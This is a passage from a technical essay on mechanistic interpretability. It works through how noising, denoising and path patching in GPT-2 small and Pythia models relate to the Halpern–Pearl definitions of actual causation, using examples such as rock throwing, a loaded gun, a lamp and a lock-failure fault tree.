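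The verdict on Suzy depends on having BH in the model. With only ST, BT and BS, the equation would be BS = max(ST, BT), the same as for the disjunctive forest fire. That model doesn't represent which rock arrived first, so it has no useful variable to hold at its actual value.

### Parallel causes and joint noising

In the OR gate, noising A doesn't turn C off, because B keeps it on. Clean freezing can't change this result. Freezing B at 1 does nothing, because B is not a descendant of A and stays at 1 anyway. Freezing C at 1 holds fixed the output that noising is meant to change. Clean freezing thus exposes a backup that *responds* to the loss of X, but not a parallel component that was already producing the same effect.

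Finding such a component requires *joint noising*, which overwrites several components with their corrupted values in the same run. In the OR gate, [A←0, B←0]¬φ is true in u_clean. Neither component passes the test alone, whichever descendants are frozen, so the pair is minimal. As in the disjunctive fire, the pair is a cause under the modified definition, and each component is a cause by itself under the other two.

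In a real network, it is much harder to check that a set is minimal, because one would have to rule out every smaller subset, with every alternative value and every choice of frozen descendants. Even without this check, if jointly noising a set S removes φ, then **S contains at least one cause under the modified definition**, though the run doesn't identify which components make up that cause. S satisfies AC2(aᵐ) with nothing frozen, so we can choose a subset of S that satisfies this clause, with or without freezing, and contains no smaller subset that does. The chosen subset meets AC1 because all of its components have their clean values in the clean run, and it meets AC3 because it is minimal.

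The bottle example shows why this caution is necessary. Noising ST and BT together leaves the bottle intact, just as noising A and B together turns off the OR gate. Yet the pair of throws is not a cause, because ST alone satisfies AC2(aᵐ) once BH is frozen at its clean value. Someone who tried only single and joint noising, without this freeze, would get the same results for the bottle and the OR gate and would wrongly treat Billy's throw as part of a cause.

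Joint noising also has a search problem. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller argues that preemption is easier to search for, since a researcher can remove the components already found and look for others that begin to matter. With parallel causes, there is no obvious place to start. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as a workable compromise.

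### Path patching as a choice of what to freeze

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a widely used form of clean freezing. They gave GPT-2 small sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone, whose name the model has to supply. The answer is "Mary", the name that is not repeated, and the task is known as indirect object identification. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They then used path patching, with an attention head h as the sender:

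1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with h at its corrupted value and every other attention head frozen at its clean value. The MLPs and layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream) recompute. Save the value that the receiver would take.
3. Run the clean prompt once more and overwrite only the receiver, with the value from step 2. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

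To find the heads that affect the output directly, Wang and colleagues used the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. Only the last layer norm and the conversion to logits come after it, so step 3 yields the same output as step 2. The experiment therefore tests

[h←h_corr, W←w_clean]¬φ in u_clean, where W is the set of all the other attention heads.

This is AC2(aᵐ) with one particular W. By the result about descendants, freezing a head makes a difference only if it is in a later layer than the patched head. A head in the last layer has no later heads to affect, so path patching from it to the output gives the same result as plain noising.

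Averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs, Wang and colleagues found that noising any one of three heads greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Noising either of two other heads, the "negative name movers", greatly increased the difference, because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. The method missed four heads in layers 7 and 8 that the task also relies on. These heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but their influence runs through other heads, so freezing those heads blocks it. Wang and colleagues found them by using the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, as the receiver instead.

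With a receiver inside the network, however, the experiment no longer tests whether h is a cause. In step 3, h is back at its clean value and the only overwritten component is the receiver, R. If r* is the value from step 2, the final run tests [R←r*]¬φ. Success makes R a but-for cause, but h need not be a cause at all. An example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall shows how this can happen. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Let the boulder be the sender and the ducking the receiver:

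- With no boulder, the hiker would not duck, so r* is "does not duck".
- Inserting r* into the actual situation, where the boulder is rolling, kills the hiker. The path patch succeeds.
- Noising the boulder itself leaves the hiker alive, whether or not the ducking is frozen, because without a boulder there is no danger.

The boulder is therefore not a cause of the hiker's survival under any of the three definitions. Testing whether connections are causes would require a finer model with a separate variable for each copy of h's output that another component takes as input.

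### Measurements of backup heads

Wang and colleagues also knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. After the knockout, other heads had a larger direct effect on the output, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers. They suspected that these backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

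Researchers later called this phenomenon self-repair. A 2023 study of the "Hydra effect" found that compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. In a 2024 study, Cody Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to layer norm and partly to neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

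None of these results alone shows how much the backups' *response* contributes. Measuring that requires preventing the response, which clean freezing does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to GPT-2 small. Zeroing the three name movers removed a direct contribution of 2.52 logits, but the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then kept the name movers at zero and froze various sets of eight heads at their clean outputs at the answer position.

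| Heads frozen | Further loss in logits | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| The eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.72 |
| Eight heads whose ablation effect grew most after the name movers' removal | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Eight heads whose activity tracked the name movers' in the clean run | 1.97 | 0.32 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 2.02 |

The last column subtracts each loss from 2.29. Freezing the backups lowers the logit difference substantially, so their response was supplying part of the answer. But the average logit difference is still positive in every row, so the right name still has the higher logit on average. These runs show that the heads contribute, but not that any of the sets W completes a witness. Whether one does on a particular prompt depends on that prompt's logit difference, and Gong and colleagues report averages.

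The result about descendants also applies to the list of backups. Two of the name movers are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10. Two of the eight backups are also in layer 9. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so these two backups cannot respond to the loss of a name mover in layer 9 or 10. Freezing them at their clean values changes nothing, so the whole loss of 0.57 must come from the other six. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by their direct effect after the knockout, but a head can have a large direct effect without having responded to the knockout.

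In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Using 2,000 prompts of the Mary-and-John kind, they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They compared the results with nothing frozen, with the main backup heads frozen at their clean outputs, and with copy-suppression heads frozen as well. A copy-suppression head attends to the name the model is about to predict and lowers its logit. When the signal for that name weakens, the head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss.

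| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the retrieval heads slightly raised the logit difference. In the 1B model, the result depended heavily on the choice of W. Freezing only the backups still revealed no loss, but also freezing the copy-suppression heads revealed a loss of 0.82, about as large as the contribution removed. In the larger models, most of the damage reached the output even with nothing frozen. Here too, the right name kept its lead on average, because the models start with logit differences of about 4 to 5.

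Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent compensation comes from a link already at work in the clean run, not from a dormant backup that switches on. Their main experiments used true-or-false questions and four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict, changed those neurons by different amounts, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer. For 68 of the units, the contribution changed linearly, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on would have stayed flat up to some point and then risen. Of these 68, 52 were "counterweights", whose support for the answer grew as the main neurons' signal weakened, and 16 were "relays", whose support weakened along with it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-related heads that the intervention could reach also changed linearly,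 and all seven were counterweights.

A separate experiment by Gong and colleagues fits this account. When they turned the name movers down in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, to 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% above its normal level. These figures are averages, so individual heads could still switch on at different points.

The dispute affects what a successful clean freeze means. As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is 1 + X + K, where K = −X, so K cancels X. X is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

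- In the clean run, the logit difference is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so φ holds.
- With X noised, it is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so φ still holds.
- With X noised and K frozen at −2, it is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so φ fails.

X is a cause under all three definitions, and the results follow the same pattern as for Suzy's throw. But X has no backup like the second rock in that example. K never supports the answer, and X was needed only to outweigh opposition that X itself caused. A successful clean freeze therefore shows that X is a cause, but not that X had a backup.

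### Does plain noising find the preempting component?

Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, in which one active component keeps a second from mattering. Mueller claims that simple ablation will find the first component, but will find the second only if the researcher removes the first beforehand.

The rock-throwing model contradicts the first claim. Suzy's throw is the preempting cause, but noising it doesn't change whether the bottle shatters, because Billy's rock shatters it instead. The three smallest Pythia models come close to this in practice, since removing their retrieval heads doesn't reduce the logit difference.

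When the backup compensates only partly, the answer depends on the measure. Let m be the clean logit difference, d the amount that X contributes to it directly, and c the share of d that other components restore when X is noised. Assume for simplicity that contributions add up. Noising then leaves a logit difference of m − (1 − c)d, while noising with all compensation frozen leaves m − d. That gives three cases:

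- If d is less than m, φ survives both experiments.
- If d is at least m but (1 − c)d is less than m, noising fails and clean freezing succeeds.
- If (1 − c)d is at least m, noising succeeds without any freezing.

With the Hydra-effect figure of c = 0.7, plain noising removes φ only if X contributes at least 3.3 times the entire clean logit difference. The same component is easy to see on a graded measure, because 30% of its contribution is still missing after compensation. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to explain why backups usually weaken a component's measured effect without hiding it. Mueller's first claim therefore holds for partial compensation and a graded measure, but fails for full compensation and often for a true-or-false φ.

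In GPT-2 small, the name movers together have m = 2.57 and d = 2.52, and c is about 0.89. On these averages, they fall just inside the first case. Even with all compensation blocked, the right name would keep a lead of about 0.05 logits.

Mueller's second claim is better supported. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same zero effect when ablated alone. No score based on these can separate them, but removing the main component can. In GPT-2 small, they removed the name movers and ranked heads by how much their ablation effects grew. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method, which estimates each head's effect in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked the name movers' in the clean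 run did almost as well, at 93%, so the intact model can help identify backups when the main component is already known.

Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, however, a backup that never acted is not a cause. With full compensation, plain noising misses Suzy's throw, which is a cause, but failing to detect Billy's throw is not an error, because his throw did not shatter the bottle. A researcher may still want to know about the backup to predict what the network will do after an edit, but that prediction concerns a different run.

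## When does denoising supply a Halpern–Pearl witness?

A successful denoising run shows that [X←x_clean]φ is true in u_corr. But the definitions are about what caused φ in u_clean, and AC1 and AC2 apply only to that context. We can't use u_corr as the context instead, because φ is false there and AC1 fails. To compare denoising with the definitions, we have to reproduce the denoising run on the clean prompt, using only interventions on components.

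### Reproducing the run on the clean prompt

This requires making the input part of the causal model. The *input embeddings* are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. The prompt remains the context, and the embeddings become endogenous variables, so a researcher can overwrite them. If both prompts have the same number of tokens, the rest of the network depends on the prompt only through these vectors.

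Other applications of the definitions treat inputs in a similar way. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) study diagrams that trace a system failure back to basic failures through AND and OR gates. They give each basic failure an exogenous variable, which determines whether it occurs, and an endogenous copy, which can be a cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* does the same for a network's input features, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income.

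Now let W be the set of all components other than X and its descendants, and let w_corr be their values in the corrupted run. W includes the embeddings and everything in earlier layers. In a language model, it also includes everything at earlier positions in the prompt, because attention doesn't look ahead. The translation takes three steps:

1. In the denoising run, no component in W reads from X or from a descendant of X. The patch therefore leaves them all at their corrupted values, w_corr.
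2. Run the clean prompt instead, overwriting W with w_corr and X with x_clean. All these components now have the same values as in the denoising run.
3. The first descendant of X to be computed reads only from X and W. It has the same equation on both prompts, so it takes the same value as in the denoising run. The next descendant reads only from X, W and the first descendant, so it does too, and so on up to the output.

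Therefore, **[X←x_clean, W←w_corr]φ is true in u_clean exactly when denoising X succeeds.**

If the embeddings were not variables, step 3 would fail. The residual stream carries them to later layers, so the descendants of X would still receive information from the clean prompt.

When researchers corrupt a run by adding Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings, the corrupted run already has this form. The prompt doesn't change, so the noise is an intervention on the embeddings in u_clean.

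### What the corrupted and denoised runs establish

The same three steps work with x_corr in place of x_clean, and then they reproduce the untouched corrupted run. Since φ is false in that run,

[X←x_corr, W←w_corr]¬φ

is true in u_clean. This is AC2(a), with W frozen at w_corr and x_corr as the alternative value. It holds for every component, including those that have nothing to do with the answer, because any usable prompt pair makes φ false in the corrupted run. The clause is as easy to satisfy here as it was for the colour of the arsonist's hat, so the sufficiency clause has to separate causes from the rest.

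AC2(b) requires φ to hold when X is back at x_clean, W is still at w_corr, and the variables in Z′ are at their clean values, for every subset Z′ of the other variables. The denoising run is the case where Z′ is empty. A successful run therefore establishes that case of AC2(b), and a failed run rules out this witness.

The embeddings alone would have been enough to reproduce the run. But every variable outside W belongs to Z, and φ must still hold when that variable is reset to its clean value. With all the non-descendants of X in W, the original definition requires this check only for the descendants of X.

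That can still be a great many checks, and one denoising run does only one of them. Suppose that the only variables in a model of GPT-2 small are its 144 attention heads, the embeddings (as a single variable) and the output. For a head in layer 9, there are 24 heads in later layers, so AC2(b) has 2²⁴ instances, or about 16.8 million, ignoring resets of the output itself. The updated clause also lets any part of W follow its equations again, which raises the number to 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

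The modified definition allows this witness only if every component in W has the same value on both prompts. That never happens when X is a component inside the network, because W then contains all the embeddings, and at least one of them must differ or the two runs would be identical. The condition can hold if X is the only embedding that differs, but denoising X then recreates the clean run.

This doesn't prevent X from being a cause under the modified definition, because a different witness may work. In the chain H₁ → H₂ → Y introduced at the beginning, denoising H₁ restores the clean output, and noising H₁ produces the corrupted one. If φ is a statement about Y, the noising run shows that H₁ is a but-for cause. H₁ is therefore a cause under the modified definition, and the denoising run contributes nothing to that result.

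### AND and OR gates in numbers

The two simplest gates, AND and OR, show how denoising can miss a cause and how it can pick out an event that the modified definition counts only as part of a cause. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* argues that binary causal models without loops are equivalent to Boolean circuits, so each gate is itself a causal model. Let A and B be the inputs and C the output. All three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and φ is C = 1.

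For the AND gate, C = min(A, B):

- Denoising A gives min(1, 0) = 0, so the behaviour does not return.
- Noising A gives min(0, 1) = 0, so the behaviour disappears. A = 1 is a but-for cause, and therefore a cause under all three definitions.

The failed denoising run rules out the witness that holds B at 0. The witness that makes A a cause leaves B at 1, and denoising never tests it.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit with this structure that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so all of them are but-for causes. Denoising the neuron restores the completion because its clean value reflects both words, but denoising the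 head doesn't, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

For the OR gate, C = max(A, B), denoising A restores the behaviour, since max(1, 0) = 1. This is the witness from the disjunctive forest fire, with A as the lightning and B as the match. The corrupted run satisfies AC2(a), and the denoising run satisfies the first instance of AC2(b). The remaining instances, which reset B or C to 1, hold as they did for the lightning. A = 1 is therefore a cause under the original and updated definitions, but only part of a cause under the modified one.

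In both gates, noising A and denoising B produce the same state, A = 0 and B = 1. The two experiments differ only in their success criterion, which is the loss of φ for noising and its return for denoising. So for any gate with exactly two inputs, noising one input succeeds exactly when denoising the other fails.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum. They conclude that noising recovers all the inputs of AND gates but not of OR gates, that denoising does the reverse, and that both recover all the inputs of ADDER gates. Their result is about which inputs change the output by any amount. The Halpern–Pearl definitions can't be used to decide whether an ADDER gate's inputs are causes until φ sets a threshold, which can turn the gate into an AND gate or an OR gate.

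Suppose A and B each contribute 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Changing one input in either direction then gives a sum of 1.

- If φ is "the sum is above 1.5", noising either input removes φ, and denoising either input fails to restore it. The gate behaves like an AND gate.
- If φ is "the sum is above 0.5", noising either input leaves φ true, and denoising either input restores it. The gate behaves like an OR gate.

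When components contribute unequally, noising and denoising can both succeed on the same component. Suppose A contributes 3 and B contributes 1 on the clean prompt, both contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt, and φ is "the sum is above 2". Noising A lowers the sum to 1 and removes φ, while denoising A raises it to 3 and restores φ. Noising or denoising B changes the sum by 1 but doesn't affect φ. B is like the smaller polluter in Halpern's river example. It would be a cause under the original and updated definitions if A could also contribute, say, 1.5, but patching with this prompt pair only sets A's contribution to 0 or 3.

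### When one denoising run is enough

In the OR gate, the remaining instances of the sufficiency clause held because each only restored more of the model to its clean state. The same argument works in general if restoring more of the clean run never removes φ.

Suppose each component has two possible values, clean (1) and corrupted (0). *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) calls a binary causal model *monotone* if its equations can be written without negation. In such a model, raising a variable from 0 to 1 never lowers another from 1 to 0. Assume φ is monotone too, so raising variables never changes it from true to false.

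**In a monotone model, if denoising a single component X restores φ, then X = 1 is a cause of φ under the original and updated definitions.**

1. In the clean run, X is 1 and φ is true, so AC1 holds.
2. In the corrupted run, φ is false, so AC2(a) holds with W frozen at 0.
3. Any instance of AC2(bᵘ) sets X to 1, some part W′ of W to 0 and some set Z′ of descendants to 1. Everything else follows its equations on the clean prompt. Compare this run with the denoising run, where X is 1 and all of W is 0.
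4. X and W′ have the same values in both runs. The components of W outside W′ were at 0 in the denoising run, so they cannot be lower now. The components in Z′ are at 1, the highest value they can have.
5. The remaining descendants read from components that are all at least as high as before. Because their equations are monotone, they are at least as high too. We can check this one descendant at a time, in the order in which the network computes them.
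6. No component is lower than in the denoising run, where φ was true. Since φ is monotone, it is still true, and AC2(bᵘ) holds. AC2(b) is weaker, so it also holds.
7. X is a single variable, so AC3 adds nothing.

In the GPT-2 small example, one successful run would then settle all 2¹⁴⁴ instances. The proof also works for numerical components with more than two values if no clean value is below its corrupted value and no equation gives a lower output for a higher input. An ADDER gate with non-negative contributions meets these conditions.

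Monotonicity also simplifies the modified definition. Alechina and colleagues show that, in a monotone model, no witness has to include frozen components. Freezing a component at 1 can only stop it from falling to 0, and that can only help keep φ true. So if φ stays true when X alone is noised, it will also stay true when other components are frozen at their clean values. To decide whether a set of k components is a cause, k + 1 noising runs are enough. One run noises the whole set, and each of the others leaves out one member. The set is a cause if φ becomes false in the first run and stays true in all the others. Deciding whether a given component belongs to *some* cause is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

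Real networks don't always meet the assumption. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, so restoring their clean values works against the behaviour and can make φ false if the logit difference is close to zero. Relabelling the values wouldn't help, because the two runs already determine which value counts as 1. The rock-throwing model doesn't fit the coding at all, because BH is 0 in both untouched runs but becomes 1 when Suzy's throw is noised and Billy's is not.

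### A component that both directions miss

Even in a monotone model, a component can be a cause when neither noising nor denoising it alone has any effect. Caltais and colleagues give an example with this structure. In Utrecht, an underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock, and the public can ring an online doorbell to alert the operator, who can also watch the camera directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

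Let φ be "the lock fails to open". All three basic failures occur in the clean run, and none occurs in the corrupted run. Noising the public's failure doesn't remove φ, because the electricity has still failed. Denoising it doesn't restore φ, because the operator is still doing the job. Yet the public's failure is a cause under the original and updated definitions. The witness holds the electricity failure at 0, its corrupted value, and the operator's failure at 1, its clean value. The lock then fails to open exactly when the public fails to act. The sufficiency clauses hold because restoring the electricity failure, or any other variable, to its clean value can't make φ false.

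A witness of this kind combines values from both runs. Denoising one component at a time cannot find it, but denoising the public's and the operator's failures together restores φ. In fault-tree analysis, such a pair is a *minimal cut set*, which is a set of basic failures that together make the system fail, though no smaller subset of them would. Caltais and colleagues prove that if every failure in a minimal cut set has occurred, each of them is a cause under the updated definition, and therefore under the original one. If the diagram is a tree, with no event feeding into more than one gate, no other basic failures are causes. A successful denoising run on a single basic failure corresponds to a minimal cut set with one member.

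Under the modified definition, the causes are instead the smallest sets whose removal prevents the failure. Here the minimal cut sets are {electricity} and {public, operator}. Preventing the failure requires removing at least one member of each, so the causes are {electricity, public} and {electricity, operator}. Each of the three basic failures is part of a cause, but none is a cause by itself.

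*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same relation to search for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. It assumes that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. A smallest set that contains at least one component from every set whose removal breaks the circuit is then a smallest passing circuit.

The table compares single-component patching with the three verdicts. Every component is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

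| Gate and component | Noising removes φ? | Denoising restores φ? | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, either input | yes | no | cause | cause | cause |
| OR, either input | no | yes | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| AND or OR, the output C | yes | yes | cause | cause | cause |
| Lock, electricity failure | no | yes | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Lock, public's or operator's failure | no | no | cause | cause | part of a cause |

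## When does denoising restore the behaviour without finding a cause?

A successful denoising run verifies only one instance of AC2(b). The other instances are further runs that restore some of the remaining components to their clean values, and φ must hold in every one of them.

Let m now be the number of variables in W, and let k be the number of remaining variables, not counting X and the outcome. The outcome is excluded because resetting it to its clean value would make φ true automatically. The original definition requires 2ᵏ runs and the updated one requires 2ᵐ⁺ᵏ. For a single component X, m + k is the number of variables in the model minus two, so the updated count doesn't depend on the witness. The original count shrinks as W grows.

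If the outcome is the only descendant of X, all other variables can go into W, so k is 0 and 2ᵏ is 1. One successful denoising run on such a component is then enough to show that it is a cause under the original definition. In the model of GPT-2 small whose variables are the 144 heads, the embeddings and the output, this applies to every head in the last layer. The updated definition still requires 2¹⁴⁴ runs for each of these heads.

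### Billy's throw and Suzy's throw

In the rock-throwing model, both children throw in the clean run and neither throws in the corrupted run. The variable BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. It is 0 in both runs, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle first in the clean run and Billy doesn't throw in the corrupted run.

| Run | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
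| BT denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT denoised, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ST denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST denoised, BH frozen at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denoising Billy's throw shatters the bottle, but only through a hit that didn't happen in the clean run. The witness holds ST and SH at 0, which leaves BH as the only variable to reset. The original definition therefore requires the bottle to shatter in two runs, one with BH reset to its clean value of 0 and one without the reset. It shatters without the reset but stays intact with it, so the witness fails.

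Denoising Suzy's throw gives the witness with BT held at 0, which Halpern uses for the original and updated definitions. With m = 1 and k = 2, there are four runs under the original definition and eight under the updated one. Suzy throws in all eight, so SH is 1 and the bottle shatters every time.

The state in which Billy throws, Suzy doesn't and BH is 0 also came up under noising, as the result of noising ST with BH frozen. There it completed a witness for Suzy's throw as a cause under the modified definition. Here the same state invalidates a witness for Billy's throw.

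In *Causes and Explanations*, the paper that introduced the updated definition, Halpern and Pearl (2005) use this example to explain why AC2(b) covers every subset of the remaining variables. Without that requirement, Billy's throw would count as a cause. They also consider the objection that a variable such as BH builds the answer into the model, and offer a version with a variable for each moment instead. Reduced to two moments, its equations are:

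- H₁ = ST and BS₁ = H₁ (a rock hits at moment 1, and the bottle is broken by then)
- H₂ = 1 if BT = 1 and BS₁ = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS₂ = max(BS₁, H₂)

Denoising BT sets H₂ and BS₂ to 1. In the clean run, H₂ is 0 because the bottle was already broken, and resetting H₂ to 0 in the denoised run leaves the bottle whole. The result is the same, although no variable records whose rock hit.

The table also suggests a way to use fewer runs. With ST denoised, SH and BH already have their clean values, so resetting them changes nothing and all four runs under the original definition are identical. In general, if a successful denoising run returns every descendant of X to its clean value, X is a cause under the original definition, and k comparisons replace 2ᵏ runs. Halpern and Pearl similarly observe that checking one run is enough in their main examples. In a trained network, the descendants are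 unlikely to match their clean values exactly unless X carries almost all of the difference between the prompts.

### When a failed witness is decisive

X may still be a cause when one witness fails, since another may succeed. In an invented network, for example, the logit difference is X + Y + N, and φ is the statement that this difference is above 0. On the clean prompt, X and Y are 2 and N is −3, so the difference is 1. On the corrupted prompt, all three are 0.

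- Denoising X gives 2, so φ returns.
- Denoising X and N together gives 2 − 3 = −1, so φ fails. Under the updated definition, the witness that holds Y and N at 0 is therefore no good.
- Noising X in the clean run gives 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, so φ fails there too. X is a but-for cause, and so a cause under all three definitions.

To reject a component, we have to rule out every witness. Halpern leaves this to the reader for Billy's throw, but the argument is short:

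1. BT can affect BS only through BH. If W contained BH, changing BT would make no difference, so BH must be outside W. BS must be outside W as well, because freezing it would fix the outcome.
2. AC2(a) requires the bottle to stay intact when BT is 0, so SH must be 0.
3. BT has no influence on SH, so SH is still 0 when BT returns to 1.
4. AC2(b) includes the run that resets BH to its clean value of 0. SH and BH are then both 0, and the bottle stays intact. No witness passes.

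Billy's throw is therefore not a cause under the original definition. It isn't part of a cause under the updated definition either, because any part of a cause under the updated definition is also a cause under the original.

### The loader

In Hopkins and Pearl's example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots another gun: D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In the clean run, A loads B's gun (A = 1), B doesn't shoot (B = 0), and C loads and shoots (C = 1), so the prisoner dies (D = 1). Few people would say that A's loading caused the death, since nobody fired that gun.

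If the corrupted run reverses every value, then A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0. B pulls the trigger of an empty gun and the prisoner lives, so D = 0. Denoising A loads that gun, so B's shot kills the prisoner. This restores the behaviour, but through B, who did not shoot in the clean run.

The witness holds B at 1 and C at 0. No variables remain besides A and the outcome, so k is 0 and the original definition requires only the denoising run. Under that definition, loading the gun is a cause of the death. The updated definition also requires the runs that free B, C or both from their corrupted values:

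| Frozen at corrupted values | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C (the denoising run) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither (the clean run) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With only C corrupted, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. Choosing a different witness can't avoid this failure, because D depends on A only when B is 1 and C is 0. The actual values are B = 0 and C = 1, so every witness has to change both.

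The modified definition doesn't allow either value. C shoots whatever A does, so changing A cannot save the prisoner, and A = 1 is not a cause. C = 1 is a but-for cause and is a cause under all three definitions.

The run that rules out A as a cause gives A and B their clean values and C its corrupted one, so it is the same run that noises C. A researcher who had done both sweeps would already have the result, but would have recorded it as evidence about C.

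The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. If B had also held fire in the corrupted run, denoising A would have given A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, and the prisoner would have lived. The false positive arises because the corrupted prompt removes what produced the death and also switches on something that was off.

Adding a variable to the model can change the original definition's verdict. One such variable is F, which represents a bullet leaving B's gun, with F = min(A, B) and D = max(F, C). F is 0 in the clean run, and denoising A sets it to 1. Resetting F to 0 saves the prisoner, so the witness fails as it did for Billy's throw. The original definition can therefore reject the loader as a cause if the model includes a step between the loading and the death.

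### A false positive that passes every run

The updated clause doesn't rule out every non-cause. In the clean run of Weslake's lamp example, switch A is at 1, and the lamp is on because B and C are both at −1. Halpern says that intuitively A's position should not be a cause, since it matches neither B's nor C's.

Take a corrupted run with A at 0, B at 1 and C at −1. No two switches match, and the lamp is off. Denoising A moves it to 1, where it matches B, and the lamp comes on. The updated definition requires four runs, but C has the same position in both untouched runs, so only the position of B can vary:

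- With B at 1, it matches A.
- With B back at −1, it matches C.

The lamp is on in every run, so A = 1 is a cause under the original and updated definitions. It is not even part of a cause under the modified definition, because the lamp stays on whatever position A is in when B and C are at their actual positions, and B and C are each already a but-for cause alone.

Single-component patching gives the same results for the lamp, the loader, both throws and the OR gate's inputs: noising has no effect on φ, and denoising restores it. But no two of these cases get the same verdicts under the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

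| Component | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| OR gate, either input | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Lamp, switch A | cause | cause | no |
| Loader, A | cause | no | no |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no |

Some people would also object to the verdicts for the OR gate. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has put in an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so this is an OR gate. Denoising the antidote in a run with poison and no antidote saves the victim, and all the further runs succeed. So the antidote is a cause of survival under the original and updated definitions, although Halpern expects most people to deny this. Under the modified definition, the antidote is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

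The modified definition avoids the three false positives because its witnesses can contain only actual values. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* adopts this definition for a similar reason, that it avoids known problems with preemption and spurious causes, and also because it is less complex to check.

### What makes the further runs fail

Each further run differs from the denoising run by resetting some components to their clean values or letting them follow their equations on the clean prompt. A witness can therefore fail after a successful denoising run only if restoring more of the clean run removes φ. This cannot happen in the monotone models discussed earlier.

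The loader does not qualify as a cause because B supports the death only at its corrupted value. With Billy's throw, the support comes from its descendant BH, which is off in both untouched runs and turns on only in the denoised run. Comparing the two untouched runs would reveal the change in B but not the one in BH, so a researcher also has to check the variables in the denoised run.

N in the invented network poses a different risk. It is inactive on the corrupted prompt and works against the behaviour on the clean one. Denoising X alone leaves N inactive, so X looks more effective than it would with N restored. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem for whole circuits and call it unsolved: a set with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full performance.

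### Reported cases in networks

To show the full pattern in a trained network, an experiment would have to restore φ by denoising a component, then lose φ again on the same prompt by returning further components to their clean values. It would also need an argument that no other witness works. None of the following studies reports all of this, but several report parts of it.

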